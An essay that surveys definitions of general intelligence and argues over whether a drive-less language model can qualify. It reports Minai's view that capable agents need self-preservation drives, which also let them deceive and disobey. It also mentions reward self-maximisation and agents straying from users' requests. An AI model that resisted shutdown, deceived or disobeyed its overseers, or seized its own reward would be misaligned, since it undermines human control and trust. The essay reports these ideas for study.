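# Can a system that processes data but wants nothing be generally intelligent?

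## The argument and the systems it is about

General intelligence is competence at many kinds of cognitive task rather than just one. People have it, since the same person can learn to cook, read a contract and find the way around a strange town. Whether a machine could have it is now mostly a question about large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and produce text themselves. These programs write software and work through mathematics. They have no body to keep alive and, on most accounts, no stake in how a task turns out. Some researchers think this keeps them from being generally intelligent, because human intelligence gets its efficiency from drives, emotions and goals. Others think intelligence depends on what a system can work out, whatever its motives.

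Part of the disagreement comes from the word "intelligence". Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that the field borrowed it from ordinary speech, where it never had a settled meaning, so rival definitions may be answers to different questions. They also separate human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do). A system could have either without the other. Someone who cares about the human level will look at results, as Chen and colleagues did when they argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that today's language models already qualify. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced that claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a system behaves and functions, whatever it is made of. Someone who cares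 about human-likeness will want to know how the system works internally, and good results will do little to answer that.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, notes that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study. People both reason well and have drives, and with only one example it is hard to tell whether the reasoning needs the drives or whether evolution just happened to supply both.

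### The argument

The case against the machines has three premises:

1. General intelligence requires efficiency.
2. Human-level efficiency requires a motivational architecture like the human one.
3. A data-processing system has no motivational architecture.

So a data-processing system is not generally intelligent.

"Efficiency" here includes both sample efficiency, which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and action efficiency, which is how few steps an agent needs to work out and complete an unfamiliar task. A motivational architecture is the set of parts that make some states matter more to a system than others, and so start, direct and stop its thinking and acting. In people, it includes drives (standing needs or urges such as hunger and curiosity), the goals that drives produce, and emotions. A data-processing system has no such architecture and turns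 inputs into outputs using patterns it has stored or learned from data.

The argument is valid only if premise 1 means efficiency at roughly the human level. If a lower level is enough, a machine could be efficient enough for general intelligence without needing what premise 2 describes. Premise 3 is true by definition, but determining whether a particular machine is a data-processing system in this sense requires some knowledge of how the machine works.

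Some people hold one premise without the other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the chance of artificial general intelligence within the decade at 50%, and Fortune (2026) reported that he counts learning from very little data among the remaining gaps. That is close to premise 1 and involves no claim about emotions. Bakshi's working definition likewise follows the AI researcher François Chollet in emphasizing how efficiently a system acquires skills over how many it has. But Bakshi considers it unresolved whether general intelligence needs real curiosity or whether curiosity is one of many ways to get a system to explore. Premise 2 needs a further reason, such as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's suggestion that emotions work like a value function, which estimates partway through a task how much reward will follow from the current state.

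A shorter argument, which doesn't depend on efficiency, is that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a data-processing system has no goals, and so it isn't intelligent at all. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, holds a view of this kind. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) gives the clearest statement of why prediction alone might not be enough. To act toward a goal, a system has to rank some states of the world above others. According to the paper, a purely predictive model has learned which symbols go together but doesn't rank any state as better or worse than another.

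But Ma and Narayanan also think that an "uncaring" algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, provided it achieves its goals effectively. They consider the ability to create new goals a human property that intelligence in general doesn't need. So they would accept the shorter argument against a pure predictor but reject it against a machine that someone has given a goal. To apply to that machine, the argument has to require a goal that the system forms or holds itself, rather than one a user sets for a single task.

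### A worked-out version

Ali Minai, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, makes much of this case in *Bounded Alignment*, a position paper published in May 2025. Minai (2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's capacity to make good use of whatever its surroundings offer, actively and inventively, in nearly any situation, even one quite unlike those it has met before. The agent must do this on its own behalf, so performing tasks for a user doesn't count as general intelligence, however many tasks there are.

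Minai then lists what such an agent needs, and includes drives in the core of the list with perception, cognition and behaviour. He calls them "a critical component of any generally intelligent agent" and contrasts animals, which have hunger, thirst, curiosity and emotions, with "passive" language models. The drives form a hierarchy. A few primal ones, notably self-preservation, are at the root, and more specific ones such as risk avoidance develop from them, up to ambition and the desire for approval in people. He thinks drives are necessary because an agent without curiosity, a sense of self-preservation and a motivation to learn could not succeed in a hazardous world that keeps changing.

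Minai's example is a robot waiter. A restaurant owner can tell the robot to serve the customers, but can't specify what to do if a drink spills, a child gets lost and a fire alarm goes off in the same minute. The robot has to come up with sub-goals, and ways to reach them, on the spot. Minai thinks even this job calls for autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and self-motivation, and that a robot without them would keep making bad choices and asking for instructions. He concludes that the attributes that make an agent capable also enable it to deceive and disobey, so the best anyone can hope for is "bounded alignment", behaviour that almost everyone affected finds acceptable almost all of the time.

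This overlaps with the numbered argument, but Minai ties drives to success in a difficult world, while premise 2 ties them to efficiency. His definition of general intelligence also contains some of his conclusion, because it excludes any system that acts only for its users, whatever its drives. The waiter example is the part that could persuade someone who starts from another definition. It supports the case for sub-goals better than the case for drives, because a robot might avoid falling down the stairs only because it couldn't serve soup if it broke.

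Subasioglu and Subasioglu arrive at a similar requirement from cognitive science. One of their five assessable components of "true intelligence" is a set of core directives, basic built-in imperatives from which curiosity and more specific goals develop. They score a frontier model with reasoning training as having none, because its objective came from outside during training, it has no persisting needs, and it explores only when prompted. But their framework is about human-like intelligence, and they grant that older systems that score higher on it can do far less. Their scores alone are therefore weak evidence of what a machine can't do.

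### What "merely crunches data" could mean

Critics often put premise 3 less formally, saying that the machine is merely crunching data. This could mean that the machine retrieves stored answers. The extreme case is a giant table of answers to questions someone anticipated, which is useless for any other question. On this reading, the machine's competence is limited whether or not it wants anything.

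It could also mean that the machine predicts from learned patterns. Such a machine can handle cases that were never in its data by applying those patterns to them, but it has no preference about how things come out. The shorter argument relies on this reading.

It could also mean that the machine pursues only goals that somebody else set. A satnav finds a route to the driver's destination and works out a new one after a wrong turn, but nobody supposes that it wants to get there. On this outside-goals reading, the machine has goals in some working sense, and the complaint is about where they come from and whether anything is at stake for the machine. Premise 3 can still hold on this reading, because a destination that a driver types in is hardly a need.

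People often switch between these readings, but evidence against one may not count against the others. If a machine solves a brand-new problem, that refutes the retrieval reading but doesn't show whether the machine wanted to solve it.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A language model starts as a large network of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They show the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes an error:

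error = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The error (using natural logarithms) is about 3.9 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.02, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then moves on to the next token. This stage uses trillions of tokens, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

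A base model doesn't reliably answer questions. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, a small, old base model, who was president in 1880. The model continued the sentence with an invented history of a president who resigned and later won election to Congress. In its training text, a phrase like that is more often the start of a passage than a request.

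None of this makes the task shallow. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, gives an example. Somewhere on the internet there is a record of a student asking a physics professor a question, followed by the professor's reply, and predicting that reply well requires some knowledge of physics.

In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of requests with suitable responses, so that it treats a question as something to answer. The stage after that is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* traces the idea back to B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning. For a language model, the action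 is a piece of writing. If the model solves a mathematics problem in two of eight attempts, the program makes the token choices in those two more probable and those in the other six less probable. The score can come from people's judgments of which response is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code runs.

The score applies to the whole attempt, so the training program can strengthen a method of solving problems that appears nowhere in the original text. The reward is a number inside that program. The model doesn't receive it the way a rat gets a food pellet, and after training there is usually no reward at all.

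Heavy training with automatically checked rewards produces reasoning models, which write out long sequences of tokens before they answer. *The Paradigm* (2025) compares this to the way a person searches through ideas before acting. *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of training to a cake, in which learning from raw text is the cake, instruction tuning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. It adds that, for agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of the computing power than this comparison implies.

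An agent is a model run in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command, until its output marks the task as finished. Piper, for example, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she told the agent there was a screenshot on her desktop. It found the latest screenshot, read the error message, and changed the code, and the game then ran.

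### Which reading fits which machine

The prediction reading fits a base model best. Large base models can recite famous passages word for word, so they do some retrieval, but GPT-2 had no stored answer about 1880 and made one up. A base model can also continue a speech by a character who desperately wants something, but the wanting belongs to the character and ends when the text moves on.

People disagree about whether the same description fits a reasoning model. Some of Piper's readers objected that later training only shifts the predictions of what is still a next-token predictor. They are right that the network outputs probabilities for the next token at every stage. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities reflect what scored well and are no longer estimates of how a typical document would continue.

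Scott Alexander gives another answer to the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum, not about surviving or reproducing. Similarly, training adjusts a model to do better on an objective, but the trained model need not represent or pursue that objective. As evidence, Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with curved shapes in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating these shapes, which looks nothing like a table of which token tends to follow which.

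This is a problem for one quick argument for premise 3. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a language model's process is aimed at minimising predictive error, not pursuing goals, and that training on human feedback merely adjusts its statistical tendencies. If Alexander is right, the training objective doesn't settle what the finished model pursues, if anything. For the same reason, enthusiasts can't conclude from the use of rewards in training that a model wants reward.

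While a reasoning model is answering a question, its visible behavior is closest to the outside-goals reading. It works toward a correct answer, and Subasioglu and Subasioglu accept that it deliberates over many steps without being told to. It also stops by itself, but it needs a question to start and doesn't deliberate between questions.

A 2026 coding agent fits the outside-goals reading more fully, since it keeps to a user's goal through many steps and forms sub-goals along the way, as Minai wanted the waiter to do. Recent work divides on whether it has anything more. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) lists intrinsic motivation among the things current agents lack. It grants that engineers can reward a system for exploring, but treats this as a synthetic substitute for interest in the task itself. It also warns that an agent with real intrinsic motivation might stray from what its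 user asked for. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) argues that agents with memory, reflection and planning have no persistent needs, and that their apparent goals come from the model's inferences over stored memories.

Those are judgments about how the systems are built, whereas *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to measure motivation. It asks models about their motivation, records which task they choose from each pair offered, and checks whether their reports correspond to their choices, effort and quality of work. It does not address consciousness or establish whether a motive seen in one session would persist into the next, as a standing drive would have to.

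## What general intelligence is taken to be

People set different conditions for calling a machine generally intelligent, so even a complete account of how it works would not settle whether it is. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

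Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several kinds of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under definitions that count task performance, but failed under those that use levels of capability, tests of human mental abilities, or efficiency at learning new skills. The evidence needed to apply definitions that refer to economic work was missing. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the individual verdicts may be out of date because the evidence is from 2024 and 2025. But the definitions gave different verdicts on the same evidence, and better evidence about the systems wouldn't remove that kind of disagreement.

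### Reward across all possible environments

The most general definition is mathematical. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They note that this is close to AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". They wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog or a chatbot, so they put no conditions on what goes on inside the agent.

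In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's situation is. In their example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess "one" every time, which wins half the rounds, but a more intelligent player would also keep track of the results in case the coins are biased. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a tester can't explain the goal in words to every possible agent, and they point out that animal trainers have the same problem.

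An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in the same way.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
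- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over its whole run.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. It halves with every extra bit.
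- Υ is the agent's score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

Simple environments therefore dominate the score. Suppose a modest learner collects half the available reward in an environment that takes 5 bits to describe. That adds 0.5 × 1/32, or about 0.016, to its score. A specialist that collects all the reward in a 15-bit environment adds only 1/32,768, about 500 times less. This is why Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, a very low score. They rank it below a program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn simple regularities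 in almost any environment. They don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. Legg and Hutter admit that K depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, which can change how two agents rank. No program can compute K exactly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

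Two features of the formula matter most for the argument against data-processing systems. The reward comes from the environment, so the agent needs no goals of its own, and the formula ignores how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter would give a high score to an impossibly large table of precomputed answers if it worked well across many environments. They have a similar reply to people who say they left out emotion. If emotions improve an agent's performance, the score already reflects that, and if they don't, they are irrelevant to building capable machines. On this definition, how much emotion matters is an empirical question.

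### AIXI, the agent with the top score

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter had devised earlier and the source of the formula. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe, weighting each one by its simplicity and how well it fits what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

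Nobody could build AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that a program couldn't settle on AIXI's choices even if it could revise its answers forever, although it could settle on choices within any given margin of the best. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a reduced version that considers only programs up to l bits long, each run for at most time t. Its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters, 2^l is about 10^30.

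AIXI is still a useful test case because it separates traits that go together in people. It has no hunger, fear or curiosity, yet it uses data very efficiently. V counts reward from the first step, so an agent that learns slowly loses points, and no agent scores higher than AIXI. But its use of computation could hardly be less efficient. AIXI is therefore the best possible example of general intelligence if that requires efficiency with data, but it fails completely if general intelligence requires efficiency with computation.

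AIXI learns efficiently without a motivational architecture like the human one, which is a problem for the claim that human-level efficiency requires one. A defender of the claim can reply that AIXI needs unlimited computation to do this, and that a brain with limited resources uses drives and emotions instead. That reply seems reasonable, but it narrows the claim to systems with limited computing power, and the defender still has to show that no other shortcut would work.

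AIXI doesn't show that intelligence can do without motivation, though. It ranks every possible future by reward, and if the reward were the same whatever it did, it would have no basis for choosing one action over another. Legg and Hutter concede that in people this ranking happens internally. When someone touches something hot, for example, the pain is produced within the person. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and gives the agent rewards, but they put that system in the environment for convenience. They also note that an agent with full control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. Their framework therefore still needs a source of value, although it places that source outside the agent.

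Solomonoff induction is an ideal predictor that, unlike AIXI, does not seek reward. It forecasts what comes next by weighting every possible program by its simplicity, and Legg and Hutter describe it as AIXI's counterpart for passive environments. It never acts, and they consider tests of prediction too weak because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### The abilities in human intelligence tests

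*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine whose thinking is at least as versatile and capable as that of a well-educated adult. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors, so he already had a definition of AGI when he answered Huang.

Hendrycks and colleagues define versatility using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Psychologists developed it through factor analysis, finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well and treating each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten of these abilities for machines and give each a tenth of the total score. They count a score of 100% as AGI.

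| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
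| Total | 27% | 57% |

The models score zero for memory storage because they can't take in new information and keep it, the way a person remembers a story after hearing it. The total depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets strong mathematics make up for a lack of memory, and its own method, which penalises imbalance, puts GPT-5 at about 24%. Neither figure is for a current system, and in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their results still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

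Motivation is not among the ten abilities or the narrower skills under them. The closest is planning, defined as devising a sequence of actions to reach a specific goal, but the tester can supply the goal. Efficiency is measured mainly as speed, such as reading rate and reaction time. The amount of data a machine needed in training doesn't affect its score.

The theory that Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed already left out motivation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists the theory's sixteen broad abilities, and none is motivational. Six of them, including smell, touch and bodily movement, have no place among the machine abilities.

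A machine with a full score would be an AGI on this definition whether or not it wanted anything. But the absence of drives from the list of abilities doesn't show that human thinking works without them. Factor analysis finds the ways in which people's test results differ, and everyone who took the tests had drives of some sort. Something they all had, and needed in order to answer any question, would not stand out as a separate ability.

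### Paradigm cases and levels of evidence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Such a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They give no formula and think any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they rely on clear cases. They count people as generally intelligent but not a pocket calculator, however good it is at arithmetic.

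Erika Johnson, in an article for the four authors' university, sets out what they do not require:

- perfection, since few people know even their own field perfectly;
- mastery of every cognitive task, which no individual has;
- similarity to human thinking, because the brain is only one way to build a mind;
- superintelligence, meaning abilities beyond those of people.

The main argument against requiring drives is that general intelligence need not resemble human intelligence. Chen and colleagues distinguish what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of evolution, so they do not treat slow learning or a lack of independent goals as disqualifying.

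Chen and colleagues then divide the evidence into three levels of strength. The lowest, the Turing test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson reports that judges in a Turing test at the same university in 2025 judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The expert level requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the best language models meet the lower two levels, and that requiring the third would disqualify nearly everybody. They don't consider any single test decisive. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head, and Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard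 to machines.

In a reply on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin says the two cases differ. When a person answers well, others already know that a human brain produced the answer, and this is part of their evidence that the person is intelligent. A large enough look-up table could give the same typed answers without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter are willing to call that table intelligent, so the example won't settle much between people with such different starting assumptions. But Maudlin is right that background knowledge affects what good answers show, just as an examiner who learns that a student had the answer sheet will think less of a perfect mark.

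In the same discussion, Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that it requires a body, they call this an anthropocentric bias and point out that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien communicating by radio. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent but would lack general intelligence as they define it, since it couldn't do the human tasks that involve controlling a body. Will Conner adds that the alien example is about intelligence, while the disputed claim is about *general* intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds that Chen and colleagues' comment also slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

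Chen and colleagues could partly repair this by saying that people set the standard for which tasks count, but a system can do them in any way. Drives would then be one means among others. But people also decide which problems are worth solving. If that is a cognitive task, a human-based definition includes it, and a machine that waits for questions doesn't do that task. The words "almost all" allow for some omissions without specifying how important an omission can be.

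In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject the human standard. They argue that people are specialists in what they evolved to do and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the greatest human chess player, but ordinary computer programs play far better. Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no real brain has enough of these to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems.

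They also reject Legg and Hutter's definition, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. No such system could get the top score, but the formula gives every agent a score, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. Their own proposal emphasizes how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is similar to Chollet's definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency.

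### Four systems under six definitions

The table below also includes the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Minai's, which requires an agent to act on its own behalf. The oracle is a system that answers any question correctly when asked and otherwise does nothing.

Only four of the verdicts come from researchers applying their own definitions: Legg and Hutter on the chess engine, Chen and colleagues on the calculator and the oracle, and Minai on language models. The rest are based on the wording of each definition, and some are debatable. The calculator and the chess engine fail every definition, so requiring efficiency or goals doesn't change their verdicts. The definitions disagree most clearly about the oracle. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it scores badly on its own because most environments don't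 include questions for it to answer. If someone kept asking it which action would bring the most reward and then carried out the answer, the pair would score about as well as any agent could.

| Definition | Requires efficiency? | Requires goals? | Calculator | Chess engine | Oracle | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | With data, in part; with computation, no | Yes, but the environment supplies them through reward | Very low score | Very low score | Low alone, very high with a questioner | Low alone, since it predicts and doesn't seek reward |
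| Hendrycks and colleagues | Speed at simple tasks only | No | No, a few percent at most | No, close to zero | High score; full marks only if it can also handle sound and images quickly | No, partial score for knowledge and language |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No, depth without breadth | Yes | Unclear, since it doesn't reliably answer questions |
| Chollet | Yes, in learning new skills | No goals of its own | No | No, skill at one task | Undecided, since right answers don't show how it learned | Low, since its skills took vast amounts of data |
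| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Autonomy, but not goals of its own | No | No | No, it acts only when asked | No |
| Minai | Not stated | Yes, arising from its own drives | No | No | No, it serves only its users | No, it is passive |

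## Whether efficiency is part of intelligence

Of the six definitions in that table, only Chollet's centres on efficiency. Premise 1, that general intelligence requires efficiency, therefore needs an argument. It also needs to be more specific, because a system can be efficient with one resource and wasteful with another.

### Data, actions, computation and energy

Suppose a person and a program both learn an unfamiliar video game. An observer could compare four costs:

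- data, or how much play each has to see before playing well;
- actions, or how many moves each makes while working out the rules and finishing the game;
- computation, or how many elementary calculations each carries out;
- energy, in food or electricity.

Using less of one resource can mean using more of another. A language model can learn more from a limited amount of text if the training program goes through it four times, which reduces the data needed but takes more computation. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives this example and points out that replay has a different drawback for people, who take in little new information while replaying a memory.

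Energy efficiency is the easiest kind to exclude from intelligence. If engineers move a program to a chip that uses half the power, its answers stay the same, and nobody would call it twice as intelligent. The need to find food may help explain why animals' brains use little energy, but that concerns how intelligence evolved.

Computation is harder to dismiss because it takes time. In the Daily Nous discussion of Chen and colleagues' article, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran suggests that intelligent behaviour has to suit the circumstances, which presumably includes being fast enough. A universal Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program, could do whatever a faster machine does, but Easwaran thinks its slowness might make it much less intelligent. A driver who needs an hour to work out that the car ahead is braking can't drive, but that is because the answer comes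 too late. If a faster computer ran the same program in time, the number of calculations wouldn't matter.

Data and actions are different because often nobody can supply more of them. A new disease may have only ten known patients, and someone lost in a forest can take only so many wrong turns before dark. A system that needs 10,000 cases or 10,000 attempts will fail at these tasks however fast it runs. Chollet (2019) adds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that gathering experience can be dangerous, so a learner that needs less of it may also run fewer risks. Premise 1 therefore needs efficiency with data and actions. It doesn't need efficiency with energy, and it needs efficiency with computation only when there is a deadline.

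### Block's machine

The giant table of stored answers seems to be a good argument for counting efficiency as part of intelligence, since it gives excellent answers but needs an absurd amount of storage. John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

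Block notes that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. He imagines programmers going through them all and recording on tape those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible.

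The tape would have to be enormous. Take a short exchange of 1,000 characters, typed on a keyboard with 30 keys:

30^1000 = 10^(1000 × 1.477) ≈ 10^1477 possible strings

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so at one string per atom, the full list would fill about 10^1397 universes. Most of those strings are gibberish, but removing them doesn't help much. Block considers an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences, with 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each sentence, and gets 10^1500 conversations. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the table needs entries only for the other person's side of the conversation, because that side determines the machine's replies. If that side is half of the 1,000 characters, the table still needs more than 10^738 entries.

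Block doesn't think the size matters, because he is arguing against a definition. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, even if nobody could build it.

### Is the table too big, or does it work in the wrong way?

If Block is right that the machine isn't intelligent, the reason could be either that it uses too many resources, which would support premise 1, or that it produces its answers by the wrong kind of process, regardless of how many resources that process uses.

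The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic version of the efficiency explanation. They held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each added step multiplies the work. On that view, a thinker differs from Block's machine in replying sensibly without the explosion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told Block that he accepted a definition along these lines.

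Block replies that "avert" is ambiguous. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking might also become unmanageable on long enough problems. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify too. He suggests shrinking the machine by using Basic English, with its 850 words. The point about people is fair, but Basic English doesn't shrink the machine enough, because a 200-word exchange still has 850^200, or about 10^586, possible word sequences. Block also suggests adding conversational tricks to a smaller table, but then the machine no longer just looks up its answers.

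A better test is to change the resources a method needs while keeping the method the same. Block imagines a universe in which matter is infinitely divisible, so that the tapes fit inside something the size of a head. The machine is now small, but it still only matches strings, and it seems no more intelligent than before. He also describes a man called Jones who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. This takes Jones almost no effort, but it's no evidence that he can play chess.

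Even the original machine is efficient in some respects. If the programmers arrange the conversations as a branching tree, each reply takes only a few steps. McDermott points out that the programmers would have to add delays, because Aunt Bertha would need some time to divide 40,803 by 203. The machine also needs no training data, because it learns nothing. But it needs an astronomical amount of memory and an astronomical amount of work to fill it.

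Block therefore thinks the machine isn't intelligent because its information processing lacks a certain "richness". This richness may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits that he can't describe it much further. It doesn't have to resemble human processing. If Martians traded with people, wrote for human journals and made films that people enjoyed, he thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that they were intelligent just because their minds worked differently.

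Not everyone accepts Block's verdict. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott doubts that it obviously lacks intelligence. If researchers one day wrote a program that models a human mind, an automatic procedure could transform it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone having to think them up. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should also grant them to the table, because the table is just an optimized version of the program. A critic can answer that the transformation keeps the replies but might destroy the processing that made the original intelligent.

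That disagreement doesn't support premise 1, because neither view makes efficiency a requirement for intelligence. Block objects to how the table works, and if McDermott is right, the table might be intelligent despite being extremely wasteful.

Compactness is still useful evidence of intelligence. No real machine could store all those conversations, so a real machine that replies sensibly to almost anything must work out many of its replies from far less stored information. But a small program can also be stupid. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

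### Does the argument carry over to language models?

Maudlin, who used the table against Chen and colleagues, accepts later in the Daily Nous discussion that it would be larger than the visible universe, but says this is irrelevant. In his view, once it's clear that an unintelligent system could produce the right answers, it's an open question how small such a system could be. He thinks language models have shown that one can be much smaller than the universe.

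Unlike the table, a language model has to construct its answer when a user types 500 characters that nobody has typed before. Ten trillion weights at two bytes each would fit on a few hard drives, which leaves no room for 10^738 entries. Weizenbaum's program also constructed answers, in a crude way, so constructing them doesn't make the model intelligent. Still, Maudlin can't simply transfer his verdict from the table to the model. The table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but to show that a particular model lacks intelligence, he needs evidence about how that model works.

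*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which Marcus wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, cites work by Loru and colleagues in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings.

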